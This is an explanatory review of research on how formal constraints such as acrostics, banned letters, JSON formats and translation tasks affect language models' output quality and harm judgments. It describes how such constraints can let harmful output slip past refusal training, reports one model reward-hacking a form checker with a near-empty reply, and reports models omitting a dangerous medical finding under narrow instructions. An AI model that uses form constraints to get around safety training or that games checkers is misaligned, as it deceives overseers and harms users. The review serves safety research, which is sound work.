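# Constrained writing tasks and language models' harm judgments

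## What is a constrained writing task, and how does a model judge harm?

A constrained writing task is a request whose stated requirements are wholly or partly about the form of the text. "Write about the sea" is an ordinary request, but adding "in four lines whose first letters spell WAVE" makes it a constrained one. Writers set themselves such rules long before computers existed. In 1939 Ernest Vincent Wright published *Gadsby*, a novel of over 50,000 words written without the letter "e". *Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he tied down that key on his typewriter (a few e's slipped through). People now set similar rules for large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and produce new text piece by piece, usually because they want something practical, such as a list, a translation, or a file that other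 software can read.

Companies that build language models train them to decline harmful requests. A model's harm judgment is its assessment, shown in its behaviour or internal activity, that a text or request would cause harm. A model that declines to write something when asked outright may still write it when the request is about letters, line breaks or languages. How often this happens, why it happens and what training could prevent it are only partly known.

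### Five kinds of task

A lexical constraint is a rule about which words or letters must or must not appear in the output. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known research version of the required-words task. The input is an unordered set of everyday nouns and verbs, and the output should be one simple, grammatical sentence that describes a common scene and uses all of them, in any inflected form. Given "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", a good answer describes a man throwing a frisbee and his dog catching it. A banned-words task instead forbids certain words or letters, for example by asking for a description of a garden without the letter "e".

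An acrostic is a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell something. *Acrostic Poem Generation* (Agarwal and Kann, 2020) defined the research task as writing a poem whose first letters spell a given word, whose content relates to that word, and whose lines rhyme. A harmless acrostic on SUN might run "Slow light on the wall, / Up the stairs it goes, / Nobody minds at all." Only the spelling is needed to make a poem an acrostic, and many people who ask a chatbot for one would settle for that.

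In a completion task, the user writes an opening, such as "The cake came out of the oven and", and the model must continue it. In a transformation task, the model reworks text the user supplies, for example by translating a bus notice into French, summarising meeting minutes, or polishing a cover letter. A format constraint is a rule about the shape of the output. It might require a numbered list, a sonnet, or JSON (a bracketed notation programs use to exchange data), as in "Name three picnic foods as a JSON list".

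Real requests freely combine these constraints. One test prompt in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" and without the letter "e", which rules out the words "renewable" and "energy".

### What a program can check

Most of these rules need only a few lines of code to check. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a program counts paragraphs by splitting the text at line breaks, and checks a bulleted list by testing whether each line begins with the bullet character. It checks JSON by trying to load the text, and gives partial marks if there is a small error. For their IFBench test, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) collected 58 such rules in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, each with its own short function.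 They included only rules that a function could check, and they acknowledge that users set others that are harder to verify with software.

These checkers are strict where a human reader would be lenient. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test built around Brazilian literature, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write an acrostic on CÉU, Portuguese for "sky". It put a heading above the poem, so the first character was a hash sign instead of a C, and the answer failed. The same poem wrongly accents *entidade* to get its É, an error that would pass a test of first letters.

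For word lists, two scores are in common use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, define them along these lines:

- Keyword coverage = constraints met ÷ constraints set.
- Instance success = 1 if coverage is 1, and 0 otherwise.

*Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) uses the set {dog, run, field} as an example. "The dog runs on the field" contains all three words, since "runs" counts as a form of "run", so its coverage is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and its instance success is 1. "The dog sleeps in the field" contains two of the three, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 3, about 0.67, and its instance success is 0.

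The false sentence "No dog can run across a field" and the cruel sentence "They made the lame dog run round the field until it dropped" both score 1 on each measure. Neither formula contains a term that could distinguish them from the earlier sentence.

The two scores can give very different impressions of the same model. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, by then an older model, used every required word 98% of the time when given three words and 13% of the time when given fifteen. A model that included each word 87% of the time, independently, would include all fifteen only about 12% of the time (0.87^15 ≈ 0.12), so GPT-3.5's outputs could still have contained most of the fifteen words.

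Nakshatri and colleagues scored word lists by counting, but they judged it impossible to write a similar program for harmlessness, because an offer to help with a crime and a statement against it can share the same keyword. They instead used a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to score text. Software can therefore estimate whether a text is harmful, but the estimate is a learned judgment and is sometimes wrong. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared several harm classifiers with human labels on 600 model responses, and the better ones were only about 80% accurate.

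Systems have scored well on form and badly on sense for some time. Lin and colleagues tested one that reached 94.51% coverage, ahead of several stronger models, largely by stringing the required words into nonsense. When graduate students ranked six systems by plausibility, it came first 3.2% of the time, against 26.8% for the best. Current models still have this problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it normally answers well and added a rule requiring exactly five numbers. The whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The form checker gave it full marks, but judge models rated its quality at 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the same model's answer without the rule. This gap has some practical importance because developers also use such checkers as rewards in training.

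Models still often fail to meet constraints on form. In *ComplexIF* (2026), fourteen models met 37.5% of individual program-checked constraints on average, but 90.6% of the requirements that a judge had to assess by meaning, such as keeping to a persona. The requirements assessed by meaning resemble what users routinely ask for, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Who supplies the meaning, and how much choice is left

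*Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) sorts constraints by whether they govern keywords, structure, or the grammatical relation between two words. These categories suit a study of how well models follow constraints, but for a study of harm it helps more to ask who supplies the text's meaning and how much the form limits the choice of meaning.

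Chu and colleagues built their experiment around something close to the first of these. They grouped nine tasks by where the knowledge in the answer comes from. In translating, polishing and summarising a text, nearly all of it comes from the user. In extending a text, explaining it or writing a story from it, user and model both contribute. In writing new posts on a text's topic, most of it comes from the model. They also distinguish task-level harm, which lies in what the user asks the model to do, from content-level harm, which lies in the material the model works on. "Translate this document" is harmless at the task level whatever the document contains. Models were more likely to produce harmful output when the material came from the user.

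The amount of choice varies just as widely. Thousands of sentences contain dog, run and field, and nearly all of them are harmless. A faithful translation of a sentence has perhaps a handful of acceptable versions, and they all mean the same thing. Acrostics sit near the word lists. Human raters scored Agarwal and Kann's machine-written poems for meaningfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, and forcing the first letters moved the average only from 2.95 to 2.79. (That comparison is a soft one, since the unforced version had also seen the letters and mostly spelled the word anyway.)

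A strict enough rule can leave a model no choice in what it writes. Balasubramanian and colleagues had models rewrite *The Great Gatsby* with various letters banned, and measured how close the result stayed to the original. Banning letters up to the frequency of "u", which makes up 3.6% of English text, reduced fidelity very little. Beyond that, fidelity fell steadily until the output was gibberish. The crudest method, deleting every "e", obeys the rule and yields "my fathr gav m som advic". On their automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where the original scores 1.00, that text still scored 0.61 and the best rewrite only 0.71, so there is some reason to doubt the measure.

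| Task | Harmless example | Who supplies the meaning | Choice of meaning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required words | A sentence with dog, run, field | Mostly the model | Wide, but narrower for long or specialised lists |
| Banned words or letters | A garden described without "e" | The model, on the user's topic | Wide, until the bans cover many common letters |
| Acrostic | Three lines spelling SUN | Mostly the model | Wide |
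| Completion | "The cake came out of the oven and" | Both | Moderate, since the opening sets a direction |
| Transformation | A bus notice put into French | Mostly the user | Almost none in translation, some in a summary |
| Output format | Three picnic foods as JSON | Whoever sets the topic | As much as the topic allows |

These differences affect what we can conclude from a bad result. If a model writes something cruel using the words "dog", "run" and "field", it could have followed the rule equally well with many kind sentences. But when a model translates a cruel paragraph, the cruelty was already in the request, and its only alternatives were to decline, translate part of it, or translate it unfaithfully. An experiment on translation is therefore weak evidence about word lists, and vice versa.

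### How a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text in pre-training, by processing billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main techniques that follow. In one, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these are typically requests paired with good answers, including some harmful requests paired with polite refusals. At each step, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the example answer slightly more likely.

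Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. Training scores these answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what people prefer. If people mark down both dangerous help and needless refusals, the model becomes less likely to produce either. Marking down needless refusals is important because a model that learned only to refuse would develop over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests that merely resemble harmful ones.

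Both techniques adjust the same weights that produce rhymes, translations and JSON, rather than adding a separate harm checker. The result is a tendency to refuse in situations that resemble the training examples. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use some of those steps to consider whether a request is harmful, but the same weights produce those steps too. A model may well have some internal signal of harm, but training does not guarantee that this signal will determine what the model writes in every kind of task.

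Products often include a separate checker. Chu and colleagues distinguish internal safeguards, which training builds into the model, from external ones, which are classifiers that screen the text going in or coming out. ChatGPT is a whole system, and the GPT model is one component of it. A blocked answer in a chat window may therefore not reflect the model's own judgment.

If training did install a general checker, refusal learned in one kind of output should apply to others. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested this with tool calls, the commands a model uses to run a search or another program. Training on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, reduced how often three models let harmful requests through to a tool. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. In other models, the same training method did not transfer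 cleanly. The study was a small pilot with one training run for each combination, but it suggests that refusal spreads beyond the training examples, by an amount that is hard to predict.

### Two explanations from 2023

The usual terms for such failures come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of that spring. *Jailbroken* proposes two explanations. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. The paper argues that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the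 model they protect.

Both ideas apply fairly easily to constrained writing. The objectives conflict because an ordinary refusal is not an acrostic, a translation or a JSON file, so a model that refuses in plain prose also fails to follow the instruction about form. The model can often avoid this conflict when given a word list, by writing something harmless that contains the words, but it mostly cannot when asked for a translation. Mismatched generalisation applies if refusal training consists largely of plain questions with plain answers, while pre-training has taught the model to write verse in dozens of languages.

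The two explanations predict different patterns of failure. If conflict is the main cause, failures should increase as the request puts more weight on the rule, even for familiar tasks. If the cause is thin coverage in safety training, failures should cluster in unusual forms and become less common once training includes those forms. Translation is a very familiar task, so failures there cannot come from the novelty of the task alone, although safety training may still have included few harmful documents to translate. Wei and colleagues offered both explanations as hypotheses, and it is easy to attribute a failure to either one after the fact.

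Later work is consistent with mismatched generalisation as a description. Bengio and colleagues write that even models trained with a "perfect" learning signal can fail to generalise to some contexts they did not meet in training. They cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a model controls a robot, and attributed this to the same kind of failure. That study used one wording per task and few trials per condition. Writing an acrostic is also much closer to ordinary chat than controlling a robot arm is, so refusal may well carry over better to acrostics.

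## What does a formal constraint do when nothing harmful is at stake?

The suspicion that formal rules weaken harm judgments combines two claims. The first is that following a rule about form leaves a model with less capacity for meaning, and the second is that harm judgment suffers as a result. Harmless tasks can test the first claim alone. If avoiding a letter or closing a bracket makes the content worse, it should also worsen an explanation of compound interest, where there are no refusals to complicate the scoring.

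### Banning a comma

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven chat models 40 ordinary requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail, each with and without a small ban on punctuation, formatting or wording. Six bans covered commas; colons; semicolons; lists and dashes; the word "the"; and connecting words such as "however". Two more banned pairs, one commas and colons, the other commas and bullets. The answers were otherwise free prose.

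A judge model then compared the answers written with and without the ban, shown in random order, and scored each out of 10 for comprehensiveness. Banning commas lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 8.95 to 6.17, a loss of 31%. Across all eight bans, with GPT-4o as the judge, the average loss ranged from 17% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 35%, more than the 26% lost by the 8-billion-parameter version.

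A judge might prefer longer answers, and the constrained ones were often half as long. Ten people with scientific training therefore rated 960 pairs without knowing which answer was which. Their ratings of coverage, correctness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as far as their ratings of style, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to length. GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and found 49.8% of them in the constrained versions. Two unconstrained answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims, so the bans cannot explain all of the missing ones.

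These bans should matter little, since few explanations need a semicolon, yet banning semicolons caused a 26% loss for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers let the model answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, against 49% when the ban applied from the start. Rewriting also raised Mistral-7B from 52% to 91% and Qwen-2.5-7B from 13% to 59%. These figures count words, so they show that length recovered, but not necessarily quality. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a failure of planning, because the models could write a full answer under the ban but started on a short one.

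The researchers' explanation is that instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, ties good answers to a few habitual templates. Versions of three of the models without this training showed small, mixed effects, from a 7% gain to an 11% loss, though their scores started at about 6 out of 10 and so had less room to fall. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-7B, whose answers shrank from 448 words to 113 when it was told to skip opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!", even though that rule restricts nothing after the first few words. The researchers also found that a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity, taken before it wrote anything, predicted the length of its answer. This adds less support than it seems to, because some of the prompts contained bans and some did not. A readout that only detected a ban would therefore predict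 length well in any model whose answers shrink under one.

The loss is easy to miss if the judge scores answers one at a time, which reduced the measured drop for Llama-3.1-8B from 23% to 3.5%. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study doesn't show how much a current leading model would lose.

Following a word ban seems to be somewhat difficult in itself. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b managed this in 72.2% of cases with reasoning off and more often with it on.

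### Asking for JSON

The effect of a format constraint is easier to measure on maths problems, because they have right answers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the tax as accuracy in free prose minus accuracy in the required format. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, and asked for responses in JSON or in one of the markup languages XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost accuracy on average.

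The loss could come from the request for a format or from software that enforces the format by blocking any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompt with enforcement on and off. The request alone caused an average loss of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement added 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

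The model recovered most of the lost accuracy when it first answered in plain prose and then put its answer into the format in a second call. This did significantly better than the one-step version in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad first did significantly better in 43 and significantly worse in 11. Formats probably reduce accuracy by shortening the model's working. Structured answers were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. The length of the scratchpad varied mostly with the difficulty of the question, whatever the format.

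In writing tasks, by contrast, asking for LaTeX lowered judged quality by roughly 5 to 16 points in five models, and stripping out the markup before judging changed little. Answering first and formatting afterwards usually recovered part of the loss, but a hidden scratchpad did not, and it sometimes widened the gap. Acrostics and word lists are writing tasks too, so reasoning models may also be affected by them.

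Three recent closed models, which companies offer only as a service, did about as well when asked for a format as they did in free prose, or slightly better, provided software didn't enforce the format. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether this comes from training on structured output, better training in general, or scale. GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy did fall by 59 points when software enforced XML, but not when it enforced JSON. The model filled the XML with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The researchers suspect that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON, in which case its steady accuracy would come from practice with that particular format.

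In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) proposes instead that a required format lowers a model's accuracy when the task already takes most of the model's capacity. Fan tested models on hard competition maths with three prompts: a bare request to think step by step, a long JSON schema, and a prose request for the same steps as the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on all three. GPT-4o-mini scored 62% with the bare request, 54% with the detailed prose and 34% with the JSON, so most of its loss came from the format rather than the longer instructions.

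The type of format mattered too. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON had only a field for the answer, and 59% when it also had one for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% under the long schema, but about half of its answers hit the length limit, and with a limit four times as high it scored 84%. Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder maths test, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). Fan's account fits these results reasonably well, but we infer "spare capacity" from the scores, and Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same without the format.

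### What constrained decoding does to the probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again:

- p′(x) = p(x) ÷ Z if token x is allowed, and 0 if it is blocked.
- Z = the sum of p over all allowed tokens.

Suppose someone asks a model whether to bring an umbrella, and it gives "Perhaps" a probability of 0.6, "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.1. If the format allows only "Yes" and "No", their total probability, Z, is 0.4. Dividing by Z raises "Yes" to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and "No" to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, while "Perhaps" drops to 0 even though it was the most likely answer.

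*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to prove that the method cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and constrained decoding divides each of these by a Z that is at most 1. If the correct answer is allowed, its probability stays the same or goes up, as it does for "Yes" above. The proof does not apply if the constraint excludes the correct answer, as it would if that answer were "Perhaps". It also assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer are fixed, and that only one string of tokens counts as correct.

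Their experiments on eleven open models are consistent with the proof. Given the same prompt and expected format, enforcement generally matched or beat free generation, and it helped most when the software also used information about valid answers, such as that they must have exactly four letters. Part of this advantage comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it is not in the expected format, even if a reader could easily find the answer in the reply. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school maths problems when asked for JSON and 86.7% when software enforced it, since a parser could read almost none of its unenforced replies. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted replies for the answer, so fixing the format alone did little to raise scores in their tests.

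Other comparisons go against enforcement. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked three models for JSON on 200 school maths problems and then enforced it. The request moved accuracy by less than 6 points, and upwards in two of the models. Enforcement then cost Qwen3-8B 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B 25.3. (An earlier run had shown a 27-point effect of format that came entirely from answers cut off at the length limit, the same problem that inflated Haiku's loss.)

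Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, book meetings by filling in a calendar entry, with and without software that enforced the JSON schema. Every entry was valid JSON either way, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept. Another small model, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement on Ray's other tasks, because its JSON was so poor without it.

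| Study | What the comparison holds fixed | Effect of enforcement on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Prompt, model and questions, with badly formatted answers rescued | Average loss of 1.6 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Prompt and expected format, with badly formatted answers counted as wrong | Mostly no change or a gain |
| Verma | Problems, random seeds and schema | Loss of 1.2 to 25.3 points |
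| Ray, calendar task | Requests and required entry, with every entry valid | Loss of 43.5 points |

The losses do not contradict the proof. There is usually more than one correct way to write a JSON entry, with different spacing or field order, and a schema may block the version the model was most likely to get right. It is unclear whether this happened in Verma's or Ray's tests. The four studies do support the conclusion that enforcement can be harmless, and that a developer has to check this for each model.

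Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to a lexical constraint. Four models had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but software blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, for instance from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, so the models still mostly conveyed the right answer without the natural words for it.

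### Leaving out what nobody asked about

An average score does not show which content a model leaves out. This matters for safety because the model may leave out the one thing that a careful person would have mentioned unasked.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short radiology descriptions. Each described a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest). The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The exclusive instruction told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two judge models decided whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding, and the table gives the share of answers that did.

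| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they may have missed some later mentions. When Shin repeated the focused condition three weeks later and had the judges read full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding 19 to 20% of the time, about twice the earlier rate but still very low. They completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten. Similarly, in a companion test with images, GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image when asked to count ribs, but nearly always mentioned it when asked to describe everything.

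One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that so were the people in the "invisible gorilla" experiment, who failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes. This defends the comparison with human inattention, but it does not show that the models failed to register the finding. They may have registered it and left it out, and we cannot determine which from the answers alone.

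For the exclusive instruction, the objection seems right: silence is what the user asked for, and the user may have had a good reason.

The focused instruction is different because it doesn't forbid anything. A doctor who asks a colleague to evaluate a nodule would still expect to hear about a collapsed lung.

Narrow instructions also do not force a model to omit the dangerous finding. Shin ran 24 of the scenarios on three stronger models. Under the two narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5 never did, although so many of its answers came back empty that only 9 focused and 21 exclusive comparisons remained. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96% of cases, and in one case called it something "I can't ethically ignore". It continued to mention the finding even when the prompt said that doing so would count as a failure.

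Answer length also seems to matter. When asked a single narrow question about the nodule, the models gave answers averaging 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers were longer and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still left it out.

The study has one author, and its 64 scenarios combine eight nodules with eight dangerous findings, so they are less varied than 64 separate cases would be. Language models did the judging, and newer models have since overtaken all those tested. The instructions also narrowed the topic of the answer but set no rule about letters or layout, so the study is related to constrained writing but is not an example of it.

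### From lost detail to harm judgments

None of these experiments included a harmful request, so they bear on harm judgments only by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on when a model judges harm. If a model has to write out its reasoning to recognise that a request is dangerous, a form that shortens the reasoning should weaken the judgment, especially in weaker models and under harder rules. Letting the model reason before it writes in the form should then restore the judgment. If the model instead judges harm while processing the prompt, fitting words to a form happens too late to affect the judgment.

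The explanation from training applies more directly to refusals. Refusals come from the same stage of training as helpful answers, so if a ban on commas can make a model depart from its template for a good explanation, a rule about form might also make it depart from its template for declining. That would be mismatched generalisation, and it would not require a shortage of capacity. Warnings may be especially likely to be left out, since a four-line acrostic has no obvious place for one.

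Even if formal constraints make a model less likely to refuse, their overall effect on harm is hard to predict, because they also tend to make answers shorter and less informative. If a model complied with a request to explain something dangerous without using commas, the explanation might be poor. An experiment would have to give the model the same harmful requests with and without the constraint, and measure both how often it refuses and how useful its answers are.

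## How often do models translate, summarise or extend harmful text?

A transformation task includes the harmful text it works on, so an experimenter cannot remove the task and be left with an equivalent plain request. Chu and colleagues instead kept the harmful passage the same and varied the ordinary task that a model had to perform on it.

### One set of passages, nine tasks

The researchers used an uncensored model, one trained to comply with every request, to generate passages that the tested models had not seen in training. The uncensored model wrote 100 questions in each of ten categories from OpenAI's usage policy. The researchers kept 50 per category, and the same model answered each one five times. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that flags text in those categories, marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. These answers, about 311 tokens each, became the test passages.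 Two people checked 400 of them and agreed, after discussion, that all 400 were harmful.

Nine models then performed nine tasks on every passage, which gave 12,213 answers per model, and the API labelled the answers too. Chu and colleagues report three measures:

- Harmful response rate of a task = h ÷ t, where t is the number of passages and h is the number that drew a flagged answer.
- Harmful responses per passage = how many of the nine tasks drew a flagged answer, from 0 to 9.
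- Groundedness = a score from 1 to 5, given by a small language model, for how closely a flagged answer kept to the passage.

The table shows the average result for each task beside the result for Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The last three tasks were to write posts about an invented ethnic group or to give advice on bringing the passage's contents to the public.

| Task | Who supplies the meaning | Rate, average of nine models | Rate, Qwen3 | Groundedness, average |
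|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Chinese | Mostly the user | 0.512 | 0.956 | 4.94 |
| Summarise in bullet points | Mostly the user | 0.400 | 0.740 | 4.96 |
| Polish | Mostly the user | 0.319 | 0.416 | 4.94 |
| Explain with examples | Both | 0.352 | 0.772 | 4.94 |
| Write a story from it | Both | 0.325 | 0.399 | 4.75 |
| Extend | Both | 0.268 | 0.433 | 4.84 |
| Suggest how to spread it | Mostly the model | 0.145 | 0.201 | 4.65 |
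| Write posts in its style | Mostly the model | 0.095 | 0.021 | 3.02 |
| Write posts on its topic | Mostly the model | 0.071 | 0.004 | 3.19 |

The rate averages 0.41 for the three tasks where the user supplies most of the meaning, 0.32 where both contribute and 0.10 where the model supplies most of it. Individual tasks and models fit this pattern less well. Explaining a passage drew more flagged answers than polishing it, and Gemini-3-Pro had a higher rate for writing posts in the passage's style (0.414) than for extending the passage (0.332). Advice on spreading a passage is also hard to assign to one of these groups. Its high groundedness suggests that the answers mostly repeated the passage, and it is doubtful that the task is still harmless once someone has read the passage.

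Across all nine tasks, Llama 3 had the lowest average rate, 0.043, followed by Llama 2 at 0.087, Gemma at 0.118 and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.217. The two newest closed models did worse: GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.355 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.389. Vicuna, Qwen3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were all between 0.43 and 0.45. (Llama 3's figure is uncertain. A model's harmful responses per passage should average nine times its rate, as GPT-5.2's do, but Llama 3's average of 0.178 implies a rate of only 0.020. It comes first either way.)

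### Is GPT-5.2 less safe than GPT-4 Turbo?

Chu and colleagues conclude from these averages that GPT-5.2 is less safe than its predecessor on this kind of request, but the breakdown by harm category complicates that conclusion. These figures are the number of harmful responses per passage, out of nine.

| Category | Average of nine models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 4.81 | 3.61 | 6.42 |
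| Sexual content | 3.52 | 3.70 | 2.84 |
| Violence | 3.35 | 1.62 | 7.25 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 2.98 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Threatening harassment | 2.03 | 0.67 | 4.57 |
| Self-harm, general | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 1.99 | 0.82 | 2.94 |
| Harassment | 1.76 | 1.11 | 3.08 |
| Threatening hate | 1.37 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| Hate | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

GPT-5.2 produced fewer flagged answers than GPT-4 Turbo in three of the ten categories. The two violence categories contain 15% of the passages but account for about half of the net increase. OpenAI's definition of violent content covers any text that depicts death, violence or injury, which would include a battle scene in a novel or a report of a road accident. A company could reasonably want its model to translate and summarise such text, so a higher count in these categories may partly reflect a change in what OpenAI wanted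 the model to do.

That explanation does not work for instructions on self-harm, where the count rose from 0.82 to 2.94. A company would probably not want that change. Gemini-3-Pro was as permissive as GPT-5.2 about violence, but its count for self-harm instructions was only 0.61. A single rate for each model hides this difference, which probably matters more than the average.

### Changing only the source of the knowledge

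The nine tasks differ in much more than who supplies the meaning, so Chu and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolated this factor. Six of the older models wrote posts about an invented subject, using the 94 passages in the hate category. The model had to rely only on the passage under one prompt, and to use both the passage and its own knowledge under the other. Human annotators judged the answers.

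GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate was 0.319 higher when it could use only the passage, a difference of about 30 passages out of 94. The increase was 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote nothing harmful under either prompt. The models seem to have followed the instruction, since the groundedness of their harmful answers averaged above 4.9 with the passage-only prompt and between 2.9 and 3.7 with the other.

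Chu and colleagues infer that models apply a stricter internal filter to what they learned in pre-training than to what the user supplies, which they reproduce with too little scrutiny. The result has a simpler explanation. A model that may use only a hateful passage has almost nothing harmless to write about. A model that may also use its own knowledge can fill the posts with an invented group's food and festivals, so it would produce fewer harmful posts even if it scrutinised both sources equally. The word "only" also makes the first prompt stricter, so the model has to depart further from its instructions to write something harmless.

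Counting refusals would help separate these explanations. If the models filter their own knowledge more strictly, they should refuse more often when they are allowed to use it. If they have more to choose from, they should refuse about equally often and write more harmless posts. The paper reports only how many answers were harmful, and either explanation could account for that result.

### What a flagged answer measures

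The same gap affects the main results. A task's harmful response rate is roughly the product of two quantities:

- rate = d × f, where d is the share of passages on which the model carries out the task, and f is the share of the resulting texts that the classifier flags.

Suppose a model agrees to 60% of requests for every task. If the classifier flags 95% of its translations and 10% of its posts on a topic, the rates are 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for translation and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for posts. That is close to the gap in the first table, even though this model is equally willing to do both tasks. The classifier had already flagged every passage in English, so it should usually flag a faithful Chinese translation too. The translation rate therefore mainly measures how often the models did the translation, and Qwen3's 0.956 means that it hardly ever declined. For the other tasks, d and f are hard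 to separate.

The classifier may also have missed more harmful text in some tasks than in others. It detected no harmful posts by GPT-4 Turbo on the topics of the 1,357 passages. But in the knowledge experiment, human annotators found harmful posts among GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 94 of those passages, even when the model could use its own knowledge and the task was nearly the same. So the rates at the bottom of the first table are probably somewhat too low.

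Refusals are not always clear-cut either. Some answers apologised for being unable to translate the original, then offered a "more polite" version that the annotators still judged harmful. Others declined to write a story but offered a summary of it.

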